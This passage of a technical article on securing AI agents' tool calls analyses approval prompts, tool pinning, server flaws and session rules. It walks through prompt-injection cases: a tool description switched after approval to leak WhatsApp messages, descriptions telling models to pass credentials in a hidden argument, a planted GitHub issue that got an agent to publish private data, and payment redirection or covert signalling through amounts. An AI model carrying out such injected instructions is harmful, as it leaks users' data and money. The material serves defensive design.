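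Narrower approvals raise *q* but also produce more prompts, and Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated. Agents that run on a schedule have nobody to ask. For repeated work, a fixed rule that an administrator has reviewed is better than an approval that a user once gave in passing.

### Tools that change after approval

Even a careful decision can lose its value if the tool changes afterwards. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a host to a trusted third-party MCP server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server gave a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, and the user got no notice or request for approval.

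The user had accepted the malicious server on the basis of a description that no longer existed.

A host can detect such a switch by pinning the definition:

1. When someone approves a tool, the host computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. It should cover the tool's name, description, input schema and annotations.
2. Each time the server sends its tool list, the host computes the hash again.
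3. If the two differ, the host disables the tool and shows the old and new text to whoever approved it.

This would have caught the WhatsApp switch before the model read the new description. But if the same user has to approve every revised description, harmless updates will soon add to their fatigue. A company should send changes to an administrator, who can review each one once for everybody. Pinning also doesn't detect changes in the server's code. An accounting server could keep the same description of `pay_invoice` while sending the money elsewhere.

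*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tool definitions be cryptographically signed and that changing one require a new registration. A signature proves who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the definition is safe, because a dishonest developer can sign a malicious one.

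*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) applies signatures to whole servers. A server publishes a signed statement of its identity and the most sensitive data it may handle. Before any tool call, the host checks the signature against a set of keys the company fixed in advance. The host also keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server, so any tool the server adds later stays blocked.

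In Metere's tests, the host refused all 27,025 different disguised or altered tool names that a language model generated, and all 14,378 forged statements. These results show that the program compares names and verifies signatures correctly, which is useful but expected, since the attacking model had no valid key. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the system. The signature covers the server's identity and version but not its tool descriptions, so attestation alone would not have stopped a trusted server from making the WhatsApp switch, and the host also needs pinning.

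### Poisoned descriptions in seven MCP clients

Pinning doesn't help if a description is hostile from the start. Huang and colleagues tested this in November 2025 by connecting seven applications to a malicious server. One tool was presented as a way to add two numbers, but its description included instructions for the model to read the user's stored credentials first and pass them in a third argument called `sidenote`. Other tools were designed to record all tool use, create a deceptive link, or get the model to download and run a script.

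The researchers rated a result "safe" if the attack failed, "partial" if it worked only in part or with warnings, and "unsafe" if it succeeded.

| Application | Reading files | Recording tool use | Deceptive link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
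| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Sixteen of the 28 results were safe, but many of these are weak evidence about the applications' own checks. In Claude Desktop and Continue, the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than the application, refused to read the files. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a terminal, which the researchers treated as unable to display a disguised link. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly. Cursor's default setting used a mix of models, so its poor results may be partly due to the models. All of the tested versions are now about a year old.

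The approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values. With the addition tool, a user could read everything on the screen, including the two numbers, and still approve the theft because the stolen credentials in `sidenote` were out of view.

### Asking questions that users can answer

If the misled assistant tries to pay payee 9020, a typical prompt might look like this:

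```text
The assistant wants to use pay_invoice (accounting)

{"payee_id": "9020", "amount": 4800}

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

The arguments are visible, but few users know their suppliers' numbers, and "Always allow" could cover every later payment. A better prompt would be:

```text
Pay 4,800 dollars to Corvin Trading (payee 9020)?

You asked for:     180 dollars to Alder Supplies (payee 4471)
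Number came from:  text in the Alder invoice
Earlier payments:  none to Corvin Trading
Reversible:        no

[Do not pay]   [Pay this once]
```

Here the host has replaced the numbers and handles in the arguments with the people, files or payments they stand for. Ordinary code should fill in every line from the request, the vendor register and the payment history. If the model wrote the explanation, an attacker could get the model to write that Alder now trades under another name.

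A host with enough information to write the second prompt usually has enough to refuse the call. It should refuse here, because the payee isn't the one the user named, and a user who wants to pay Corvin Trading can ask for that. Prompts are more useful for questions whose answers aren't in the company's records, such as whether an unusually large Alder bill is correct.

The host should also ask for approval rarely. One good reason to ask is that the agent's permissions would expand, which was true of only 6 percent of policy updates in Progent's tests. Another is that a call would have an irreversible effect, unless the user has already specified that effect exactly. A user who types "pay Alder 180 dollars" has already approved that payment and gains nothing from confirming it. The host should rely on an administrator, not the server's annotations, to identify which tools have irreversible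 effects.

Approvals should expire when the task ends, or sooner if they cover a payment. An approval for one payment should work only once. If the tool's definition, the contents of a batch or the destination account changes before the call runs, the host should cancel the approval and ask the user again.

### Measuring the protection that approval gives

None of these studies measures how well people catch a wrong payment in their own work. Anthropic's testers judged shell commands in an artificial project, Zhang and colleagues' AgentDojo test withheld calls without asking anyone, and Huang and colleagues tested applications, not users.

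A randomised trial could fill this gap. Office workers would use an agent for their normal tasks over several weeks, after agreeing to security tests at unannounced times. The researchers would replace some proposed calls with harmful ones and block them from taking effect. Some replacements should be obvious, such as deleting a folder, while others should change only a payee or an amount. The replacements should be rare, because people who see an attack every hour will be unusually alert.

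Each worker would get one of four arrangements: a plain prompt for every call, the same prompt with an "always allow" button, a detailed prompt only for expansions and irreversible effects, or an automatic check with no prompt. The researchers would then compare how many harmful calls each arrangement stopped, how many legitimate calls it blocked and how much time it took. The second and third arrangements matter most because they would show how much protection the "always allow" button removes and how much the detailed prompt can restore.

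## Whether argument checks hold in deployed servers

A rule or an approval protects a company only if some code applies it to the call that actually runs. If an administrator restricts a server to one folder but the server opens any folder named in a call, the restriction has no effect, and the administrator has no reason to suspect this. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and named enforcement at run time as one of the two main remaining gaps.

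Most reports of failed argument checks in real products come from security companies that sell protection against such failures. Vulnerability records and the product makers' fixes confirm many of the flaws, but not the security companies' estimates of how many systems are at risk.

### What public servers let agents do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the source of the opening section's count of 177,436 public MCP tools. The tools came from 19,388 servers, and a language model sorted them by their direct effect.

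| What the tool does | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses data or plans | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Changes something outside the agent | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Tools that change something rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Fourteen experts each checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 81 percent of them.

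The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers and count installations, not calls. Stein also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. This is a crude measure of use, since someone may install a server for one tool and ignore the rest. It is a better measure of which tools agents are allowed to call, because an agent normally receives every tool on an installed server unless someone removes some.

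Argument rules are hardest to write for general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run code, and these tools grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. Narrow tools with high stakes, such as `pay_invoice`, are also becoming more common. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Developers also increasingly use AI to write the servers. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. Stein did not test whether these servers check their arguments better or worse than others.

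There is less evidence on credentials. Stein did not record which keys users give their servers. Surveys of access are also limited, although Surapani and colleagues cite a study by Goel that lists overprivileged tools among the recurring risks.

The largest counts of exposed systems come from OX Security, a company that sells code security software. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, it reported more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. It also found over 915 public installations of LangFlow, an open-source program owned by IBM. LangFlow's developers designed it for local use, and it gave a session token to any visitor, who could then change its MCP settings. These counts don't show how many machines held a valuable key.

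### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is a program that records the history of a project's files in a folder called a repository. Anthropic's `mcp-server-git`, a reference server that shows other developers how to use MCP, lets an agent work with repositories.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that the company, which sells controls for AI agents, found in 2025. An attacker could exploit all three by planting text in a web page or project file that the agent would read. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability.

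In one of them, CVE-2025-68145, an administrator could start the server with a `--repository` option that was meant to restrict it to one repository. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server never checked the paths in later calls against that option, so an agent could work in any repository the server could reach.

This broke complete mediation because the server never applied the limit to any call, even though the administrator had named the folder in the start-up configuration, where the model could not change it. The corrected server follows any links to find the real locations of the configured and requested folders, and refuses requests outside the configured one.

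GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) describes a tool, `git_init`, that could create a repository in any folder the server could reach. The server's other tools worked only on existing repositories. Once `git_init` had turned a private folder into a repository, those tools could work there too, and an agent could use them to read the folder's files into its context.

The maintainers intended the server to work only with existing repositories, so none of its intended tasks needed this tool. Offering it violated least privilege, and the maintainers removed it. Removing the tool is a stronger fix than adding a path check, which a later code change could break.

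The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-68144, affected `git_diff` and `git_checkout`. An argument should accept only the values its purpose requires, which for these tools means a value that identifies a version of the project, but the tools passed any text they received to Git. Git treats some text as options that change what it does, and an attacker could use such options to overwrite files, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025). The fix rejects any value that begins with a hyphen, as options do, and then uses Git to check that the value identifies a real version.

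The flaws were more dangerous on a computer that also ran Anthropic's filesystem server, which lets an agent write files. Git can run programs named in a repository's settings. With the Git server alone, an attacker could read or destroy files but had no easy way to write those settings. If the filesystem server was also running, injected text could get the agent to write them, and Git would then run a program of the attacker's choice.

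Cyata reports that most setups had either the filesystem server or an editor that could write files. An administrator who reviewed each server separately could have missed the danger, so the company recommends checking which servers run together.

The repairs took almost six months. Cyata's researchers first reported the unchecked paths to Anthropic on 24 June 2025, and the report was marked "informative" the next day. Anthropic reopened it in July, after a second report showed that an attacker could run code, and accepted it in September. Version 2025.9.25 removed `git_init`, and GitLab lists 2025.12.18 as the version that fixed `git_diff` and `git_checkout`. The repository limit also stayed broken until December.

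### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

A check can work as intended and still fail because a fact it relies on has changed. This happened with ForcedLeak, a flaw that the security company Noma found in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for running agents on customer records. The flaw doesn't depend on MCP, but any list of permitted addresses can fail the same way.

An attacker could put instructions for the agent into a public sales enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent could include customers' email addresses in an image's URL. Loading the image then sent the addresses to whoever controlled the site hosting it.

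Salesforce already had a rule that should have prevented the ForcedLeak data leak. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, points to the company's content security policy, which tells a browser which sites a page may load content from. But ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* reports that the list of permitted sites included expired domains. Anyone who registered one of them could receive the data, because the policy still permitted that domain.

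Noma, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), also blames the model's inability to tell data from instructions. That explains why the agent followed the instructions in the form. But the data could leave only because the list of trusted domains still included one that Salesforce no longer controlled.

Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025. It took back the expired domain and, from 8 September, blocked its agents from sending output to any address outside a list of trusted ones. Customers' administrators have to add every outside domain their agents need, as TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains. The new rule is stricter, but each customer has to maintain its own list, and the domains on it can expire too.

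The office assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the staff directory includes an outside bookkeeper who uses an address at her own domain. If she closes her business and the domain lapses, a stranger can register it and receive her email. The policy will still allow the assistant to write to her old address.

### The dispute over commands that start local servers

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command, which it usually takes from a configuration file. The official MCP development kits run whatever command an application gives them. If the command doesn't start a server, the application receives an error only after the command has run. Anyone who can set the command can therefore run a program on that machine without making a tool call that a policy could check.

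OX Security calls this a critical flaw in MCP's design and estimates that it affects up to 200,000 installations. Its researchers ran commands on six live services and listed vulnerabilities in ten products, three of which the makers had patched by publication. These demonstrations are stronger evidence than the estimate. The 150 million downloads that the company also stresses don't show how many machines are exposed, and many applications never let an outsider set the command.

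Some of the affected products had tried to restrict it. OX Security gives three useful examples:

- Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers on its settings page. Its own server still accepted a local command if a logged-in user altered the request.
- Flowise, a program for building agents, permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. One permitted command had an option that ran other commands.
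- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent change the file that listed which servers to start. Injected text could add an entry, which then ran without the user's approval.

Anthropic declined to change the design. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic told the researchers that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose software passes commands to the same kits, also said the behaviour was expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and to make developers responsible for securing their code.

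The Model Context Protocol project takes a similar position in its security policy. Once someone starts a malicious local server, it can run any code, and the project warns that the local connection "is not a sandbox". Companies that want local servers to run with fewer privileges have to set up the isolation themselves.

Anthropic's reply is reasonable for people who edit the configuration on their own computers, because they can already run any command there. But it doesn't apply to a public website where a visitor supplies the command, because the machine's owner has no chance to refuse. It doesn't apply to Windsurf either, if the researchers' account is right. Even when a permission prompt appears, the user may approve a dangerous command, as most people in Anthropic's experiment did.

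OX Security proposes remedies of varying strength. The kits could require developers to set a flag that marks the function as dangerous, which would warn developers but block nothing. They could also accept only listed commands, but a list of command names can fail, as it did at Flowise. The best suggestion is for developers to write out each complete command in advance and let users choose one by name, so that outside text never becomes part of a command.

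### Four causes and how to test for them

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts threats by the control that fails, such as access control, input validation or network isolation. That helps a company decide which team should fix a problem. Sorting the cases above by cause shows more clearly what to test.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody had written a rule for the tool or value | `git_init`, `git_diff` and `git_checkout` |
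| The check interpreted the value differently from the program that used it | Flowise |
| The list was out of date | ForcedLeak |
| The call could bypass the rule | The `--repository` limit, Letta, Windsurf |

To find missing rules, a tester can set up a disposable copy of the system and list every argument of every tool. For each argument, the tester sends a harmless value that no legitimate task would need, such as the path of a dummy file outside the permitted folder. If the call succeeds, the argument needs a rule. The tester should write these calls directly rather than ask a model to make them, because a cautious model may refuse, and the missing rule would go unnoticed. The tester can also use the list to find tools that no task needs, such as `git_init`.

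A check that misinterprets a value needs a different test. For every value *v* that the check accepts, the following should hold:

effect(*v*) ∈ permitted effects

Here effect(*v*) is what the final program does with the value, regardless of how the check interpreted the text. The tester picks one forbidden effect, writes the call that causes it in as many ways as possible, and records what the final program does each time. At Flowise, the problem would have shown up in a record of the programs that actually started, but not in a record of approved command names.

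The repaired Git server reduces this risk by using Git to interpret the version name, so the check and the action use the same interpretation. The value's meaning can still change between the two. If someone redirects a link after the server checks a path, the server may open a different file. The server should therefore open the file and confirm which file it has opened before reading from it.

Hostile calls test whether the code follows the list, so the company has to check separately whether the entries are out of date. Each entry should have an owner, a reason and the date someone last confirmed it. A program can check every day that a permitted domain is still registered to the same party and that a payee's account still belongs to the supplier. The company can also remove a dummy supplier from the accounts and measure how long the assistant can still pay it, which could be seven days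 if the host copies the vendor register once a week.

The tester looks for a bypass by repeating a refused call with the same credential through every other available route. Suppose only the office assistant's host enforces the 500-dollar limit. If a colleague connects a coding agent in another host to the same accounting server with the same key, the server will accept a payment of 4,800 dollars from that agent. The tester should try the refused payment from a second host, through a direct request to the server, and through any settings page. The tester should also have the agent try to edit the policy and the list of servers.

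Surapani and colleagues similarly trace one refused call and show that the outcome depends on where the check runs. The safest place is a point every route passes through. For payments, that point is the accounting system or the key, although the user's request isn't available at either.

These tests should run again whenever a server, tool or policy changes. The `--repository` limit had a plausible name and the server started normally with it, so only a call that the limit should have blocked could show that the limit did nothing.

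### Data that would show which cause dominates

These cases can't show which cause is most common, because researchers chose what to examine and companies chose what to disclose. CVE records probably also undercount outdated allowlists, because they usually describe flaws in particular versions of a product, and one company's neglected allowlist has no version to patch.

Standard vulnerability labels don't distinguish a missing rule from one that the server ignores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), two entries in a public vulnerability database, both classify the flaw as path traversal, which is access to files outside an intended folder. In the first, `git_init` had no limit on its path, so a developer would need to write one. In the second, the server ignored the limit set by the `--repository` option, so a developer would need to make the server apply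 it.

Severity scores are a poor way to weight the cases. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw in `git_diff` and `git_checkout` scores 8.1 out of 10 under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 6.4 under version 4.

A useful incident report would record:

- the rule that the company intended, and whether anyone had written it down
- the value that the check examined and the one that the final program used
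- the date on which someone last confirmed the relevant list entry
- the route by which the call reached the tool
- whether an attacker or a researcher exploited the flaw, and what the company lost

Two reviewers could then independently assign each incident to a cause and publish how often they agreed. Some incidents will have several causes, so the reviewers should record every cause and say which single repair would have stopped the harm. They should also include attempts that a check blocked, since a record of successful attacks alone can't show how often each kind of check works.

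Incident reports would still leave out flaws that nobody has noticed. An audit of randomly chosen servers could find some of them, and Stein's list of 19,388 servers would be a good starting point. Testers could install 300 servers in isolated copies and look for missing rules, misinterpreted values and bypasses. With that sample, they could estimate the share of servers with each problem to within about six percentage points. They should also report results weighted by downloads, because a flaw in a popular server matters more.

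Such an audit couldn't measure outdated lists, which belong to the companies that deploy servers. To study those lists, researchers would need the companies to share how old their entries are and how many still point to the right party.

If most losses turned out to come from missing rules, companies would gain most from refusing calls by default and removing unused tools. If most came from bypassed rules, companies should move their existing limits from the host into the server or the key before writing new ones.

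## When every call is permitted and the result is still harmful

Suppose the office assistant passes all of these tests. The company's fixed policy applies to every call by every route, and the vendor register and staff directory are up to date. An attacker who controls what the model writes can still do harm using only calls that the policy permits.

### One payment below the limit

The company allows payments of up to 500 dollars to registered suppliers. If the Alder invoice is for 180 dollars and injected text changes the amount to 480, the payment passes. The room this leaves the attacker is

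limit − true amount = 500 − 180 = 320 dollars.

If Alder's bills have stayed between 170 and 190 dollars all year, the administrator could give Alder its own limit of 200 dollars, which leaves only 20 dollars. This doesn't work for suppliers whose bills vary widely. Payee 9020 has no billing history, so its limit would have to come from a general rule for new suppliers. That rule could set the limit at zero until someone has paid the supplier by hand.

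The text of an email leaves far more room for misuse than an amount does. The policy lets the assistant read the inbox and write to Priya, so it also permits an email to Priya that contains the whole inbox. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent has legitimate access to data but uses it in a tool call without authorization. The paper distinguishes a valid call, which fits the tool's schema, from an authorized one, whose contents suit the task, the purpose and the destination. Its monitor checks for both, down to individual data fields, before a tool runs. Someone still has to decide which fields may go to Priya, and for what purpose.

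### Many payments below the limit

The 600-dollar daily limit allows only the first of ten 480-dollar payments, which total 4,800 dollars. The policy check needs a record of earlier payments to apply that limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls such a policy stateful because it reads information that changes as the system runs, while a stateless policy reads only the current request. Refunds, travel budgets and cloud quotas need stateful rules too. Some agent software, such as Omnigent, can already refuse a request or ask a person once a session or a user has spent too much.

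Whether a spending limit prevents harm depends on when the software adds up the spending. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up an agent's model fees, describes a cut-off that ends a session once its total cost exceeds 5, 10 or 50 cents, depending on the setting. The cut-off stops later calls but doesn't cap spending in the turn that exceeds the threshold. Going over by a few cents in model fees is harmless, but if a 600-dollar limit on payments worked this way, the assistant could make two 480-dollar payments before the cut-off took effect.

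*Agent libOS* (2026) avoids this. Before an operation starts, the system reserves the most that operation could use, then corrects the amount afterwards. If a connection drops and it's unclear whether the operation went through, the system counts the full reservation against the limit unless it has a better measurement. For payments, this would sometimes block a legitimate call, but it wouldn't let an attacker exceed the limit by causing errors.

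In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands work to another gives up part of its own budget, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so an agent that gave its helper a budget of minus 400 dollars would have raised its own by 400 dollars. It also kept running after the dollar budget had reached zero. The developers fixed both faults in the next release.

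Even a perfectly enforced daily total limits the speed of a theft more than its size. If nobody notices for 30 days, and the assistant keeps reading the attacker's text, the loss could reach

600 dollars × 30 days = 18,000 dollars.

The company therefore also needs a limit over a longer period, such as 1,000 dollars a month for any new supplier, or someone who compares payments with invoices every week. A budget applies to good and bad payments alike. *Agent libOS* states that a budget limits how much permitted work may run but "does not authorize that work".

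### Three capabilities that together allow data theft

Totals work for money because money comes in countable amounts. They work badly for information, since a single email can hold an entire inbox. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside

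To steal data, an attacker puts instructions in untrusted content that the agent reads, uses the agent's access to fetch the data, and receives it through the agent's outside communication. Removing the untrusted content, the access or the outside communication prevents the theft.

The office assistant's `read_inbox` alone provides both private data and untrusted content, because the inbox is private and anyone can send an email to it. The company's policy seems to remove the way to send data out by allowing email only to colleagues. But Willison warns that the ways to send data out are almost limitless, and include loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Even a payment can carry a little information. The owner of payee 9020 sees the amount of each payment, so an assistant that pays 47.11 dollars could be telling the attacker that the office door code is 4711.

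The three capabilities often come from different servers. Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe a demonstration in which a calendar server supplied an attacker's text from a malicious event, and a tool for running code could send data out. Neither server's developer could have known that a user would connect both. The maintainers conclude that the risk belongs to the session rather than to any single server. Willison notes that companies usually fix such flaws in their own products by blocking the route data would take out, but they can't do this for combinations that users assemble themselves.

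The condition applies only to data theft. A payment to payee 9020 requires untrusted text and a payment tool, but no private data. Harm can also occur when nothing leaves the company. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of a planning tool that receives confidential data without the access controls that data requires. It proposes combining the rules of all the tools into one set of controls for the whole session before the session begins.

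### How a public issue exposed private repositories

GitHub's MCP server has all three capabilities. The security company Invariant Labs, in a report published on 26 May 2025, showed how an attacker could use them together. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the researchers set up an account with a public repository called `pacman`, which held a simple game, and several private repositories. The attack took four steps:

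1. The attacker filed an issue on `pacman`. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, it praised the project, regretted that the author was not widely recognised, and asked for the README files of all the author's repositories to be read as material for a new chapter.
2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in `pacman`.
3. The agent read the planted issue and then fetched information from the private repositories.
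4. It put that information into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. Because `pacman` was public, anyone could read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The server had no bug that GitHub could fix, and none of its tools was malicious. The agent could reach the private repositories because the server works with the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking could prevent the attack, but the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". The GitHub issue used in the attack also reads like a friendly suggestion, and Invariant Labs says many off-the-shelf injection detectors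 miss it.

The agent needed only the issues of one public repository to do what the user asked. The table shows what the attacker could still have done if the agent's token had given it less access.

| What the token permits | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | Read the private repositories and publish their contents |
| Reading all repositories | Read private data, but publish it only through another tool |
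| Reading and changing `pacman` only | Open an unwanted pull request with no private data from GitHub |
| Reading issues in `pacman` only | Mislead the agent's summary of the issues |

Any of the three narrower tokens would have stopped this leak, and the last would have been enough for the task.

Invariant Labs considers fixed tokens too rigid for many agents and proposes a per-session rule instead. Once the agent has used one repository, the host refuses any call that names a different repository or owner. In the demonstration, the agent opened `pacman` first, so the rule would have blocked access to the private repositories. It would also stop a user from having the agent copy code between two of their own projects. The rule works only if its list of repository tools is complete and every tool takes the repository as an argument. A search tool that covers the whole account might have no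 `repo` argument to compare.

### Withdrawing outside communication during a session

Session rules can cover more than one server. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested that once a session has read untrusted content, the host should block any action that could send data out, or ask a person first. Surapani and colleagues similarly propose requiring an agent that has read untrusted content to get new authorization before it writes anything in the same session, even if it already has access to the tool it needs.

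The host can do this with two flags that turn on during a session and never turn off:

```python
def record_result(tool, session):
    if tool in READS_UNTRUSTED:
        session.untrusted = True
    if tool in READS_PRIVATE:
        session.private = True

def may_act_outside(session):
    return not (session.untrusted and session.private)
```

This version blocks outside actions only after the session has read both untrusted and private content. A stricter version would check only `session.untrusted`. The table compares the two, counting payments as outside actions. It assumes that the stranger's enquiry and the Alder invoice are untrusted but not private, and that the assistant has read nothing else.

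| When the host blocks outside actions | GitHub leak | Reply to a stranger's enquiry | 480 dollars to payee 9020 | 180 dollars to Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After untrusted and private content | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| After any untrusted content | Stopped | Blocked | Stopped | Blocked |

The first rule targets data theft and doesn't affect most ordinary work. The second also protects the money, but the assistant then needs a person's approval to pay any invoice it has read.

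In the FIDES tests described earlier, an ordinary agent completed about half as many AgentDojo tasks on average when a policy on untrusted data was applied. That policy restricted more than outside communication, so the first rule in the table should reduce task completion less.

A company can recover some of these tasks by having the agent finish its outside actions before it reads anything untrusted, or by starting a new session with the flags off. But text from the old session may survive in the agent's notes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a planted document could corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. The host should therefore save the flags with any note the agent keeps, and turn them on again when the agent reads that note.

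Session rules also depend on the host recognising every outside action. *AGATE* (2026) points out that a host sees the calls a model proposes but may not see what other programs and remote services do as a result. If the agent runs a script that contacts a website, a network limit may be the only control that can stop the connection.

### Rules on the order of calls and on the agent's own goals

Some tasks need a rule that connects one call with the results of another. Tiffany and colleagues use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". The rule can't name the recipient in advance because the agent has to look them up. Their policy language can require the agent to list last week's transactions first, then pay only a sender and an amount from that list. The rule should take both values from the same transaction. Otherwise, a stranger who sent $1 could be refunded the $400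 that someone else sent.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses how an agent's task can widen without a single forbidden call. This can happen on a long task as the agent sets itself smaller goals, replaces the ones that fail and hands some to other agents. If the payment to Alder fails, for instance, the assistant might decide to settle every open Alder invoice instead.

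In the simplest example, a user asks an agent to find out why a software release failed. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version, record a review, and direct customers to the selected version, but it must not direct customers to a version nobody has reviewed.

safe: select unreviewed version → record review → direct customers to it

unsafe: select unreviewed version → direct customers to it

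The last call is the same in both sequences. A check that uses only the current call must return the same result for both, so it either blocks the safe sequence or allows the unsafe one, however carefully someone writes the rule.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to check each new goal before the agent can act on it. A person or a trusted service first approves a contract for the whole task. It specifies the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden outcomes, the resources the agent may use, the duties it still has to perform and what counts as success. To add or replace a goal, the agent submits a structured description of every sequence of actions the goal could lead to. Code outside the model requires that

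new goal's sequences ⊆ what the parent goal still allows ∩ what the contract still allows.

The code also checks that no sequence of calls leads to a forbidden outcome and that the new goal doesn't drop a duty, such as the review. This is like Progent's rule that a policy may only become narrower, but it applies to sequences instead of single calls. The model's explanation of why it needs the goal has no effect on these checks.

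A second check runs just before each action. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the code approved the goal, the agent has to get approval again. If the code can't reach a decision, the action doesn't run.

The researchers tested this on 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one plan stayed within the task and the other went beyond it. All 48 legitimate plans ran to completion under every check in the table. The table shows how each check handled the other 48.

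| Check | Plans stopped before completion | Plans that reached a forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
| Inspection of the final result | 4 | 33, all noticed too late |
| Full history and planned sequence | 37 | 0 |
| Complete system | 48 | 0 |

Knowing the history and the planned sequence was enough to prevent every forbidden outcome. The complete system stopped 11 more plans. Five of these used resources outside the task, five relied on outdated approvals, and one combined goals without the required evidence.

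These results are weak evidence of how the system would work in a company, because the researchers wrote both the cases and the contracts, and the tests needed no language model to produce the plans. The zero in the last row shows that the code enforces a contract correctly. The study does not cover translating ordinary requests into contracts, so it does not show whether an administrator could write a good one for "pay this month's bills".

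Checking is fast for small plans, with a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds per goal. But when several goals run side by side, the code has to consider every order in which their steps could mix. For goals with ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₘ steps, the number of orders can reach

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ)! / (ℓ₁! × ℓ₂! × … × ℓₘ!).

The steps of two five-step goals can be interleaved in 252 ways, and those of three in 756,756. The program stops at 4,096 combinations and refuses the request. It checks which resources a goal may use but doesn't add up amounts, so the company would still need its daily payment limit.

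### Limits on what an agent can work out

Information can add up across calls, just as payments can. Suppose the assistant is allowed to see the company's monthly payroll total but not individual salaries. The total was 52,300 dollars in May and 57,500 in June, and the staff directory shows that Priya joined on 1 June. If nothing else changed, she earns 5,200 dollars a month. The assistant has worked this out from three permitted reads, none of which contained a salary.

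Surapani and colleagues compare the harm that permitted calls can cause together with an old database attack, in which someone combines several permitted statistical queries to uncover one person's record. Agents make the problem worse because users want them to combine sources.

Their review rates ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. The least satisfied is what they call aggregation bounds, which let an agent combine only the information its task needs. Eight families do not address this requirement, and the other two, information-flow control and provenance records, address it only in part. All three example systems in the review, including an MCP server with OAuth and Amazon's Bedrock Agents, received the lowest rating.

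The ratings are the judgment of two of the researchers and cover only the literature they reviewed. They also concern information, so they don't show that companies can't cap payments. Surapani and colleagues mention query budgets and human approval for sensitive conclusions as possible directions, but think a real solution needs a new way to reason about whole workflows. Zhu and Wang's contracts don't provide one, because they restrict an agent's actions but not its inferences. For now, the best protection is to keep the payroll total out of any task that doesn't need it.

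### Cap the loss, ask a person or redesign the task

A company can treat the remaining harm as a business loss and cap it. A cap costs little and lets the assistant work normally below the limit. The company also knows how much it can lose before someone notices. Caps suit payments and model fees but not secrets, because a single leaked file may be the only one that mattered.

Asking a person is the usual choice for serious actions. Surapani and colleagues would require renewed approval for payments, external messages, deletions, permission changes and software releases. Anthropic's testers, however, refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Prompts work better when there is also a cap, because the cap forces the attacker to ask more often. To take 4,800 dollars in payments of 480, the attacker needs ten approvals. If the user has an independent 13.6 percent chance of refusing each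 one, the chance of at least one refusal is

1 − 0.864¹⁰ ≈ 77 percent.

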